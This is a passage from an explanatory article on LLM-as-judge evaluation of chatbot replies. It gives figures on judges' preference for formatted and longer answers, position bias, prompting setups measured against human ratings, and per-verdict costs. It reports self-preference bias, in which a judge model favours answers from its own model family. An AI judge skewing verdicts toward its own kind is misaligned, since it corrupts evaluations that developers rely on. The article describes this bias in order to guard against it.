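| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | −0.04 |

People may find formatted text easier to read, so Soumik had two annotators compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while four of the five judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. In comparisons between chatbots and people, replacing the cosine with a judge could therefore still give the chatbot an unfair advantage, because chatbots often use headings and lists and people in conversation rarely do. Removing the formatting before judging is an easy precaution.

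The preference for length was less uniform. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five judges preferred the full one 88% to 100% of the time, so length alone did not determine their choices. The order of the answers hardly mattered, with a position bias of at most 0.04. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) lists position bias at 5% to 15% in a table of "reported or expected" values, which suggests that such figures depend heavily on the model and the test.

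In the same table, self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour answers from its own family of models, is 10% to 25%. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls this bias particularly concerning because it can directly undermine an evaluation. The obvious precaution is to use a judge whose developer made none of the chatbots under test.

Careful instructions can improve a model's judgments to a degree. In the best configuration in Soumik's study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was told to reason step by step and grade five criteria. The comparison was then repeated with the answers in the opposite order, and differing verdicts counted as a tie. The results matched human preferences in 71% of 400 comparisons from the benchmark MT-Bench. The same procedure raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%. Newer models may do better, but a developer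 should check this by running the wrong-answer test and the comparison with human ratings on the judge as well.

At the prices in that study, a verdict cost about $0.001 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $0.015 with Claude Sonnet 4. For a service with 100,000 replies a day, judging every reply would cost about $100 or $1,500 a day. If similarity flags 3% of replies, judging only those would cost $3 or $45. A random sample of the unflagged replies should also be judged, because the fluent wrong answers and the echoes will be among them. A sample of 1,000 is enough to estimate a 5% error rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, if the judge has the facts needed to identify errors.
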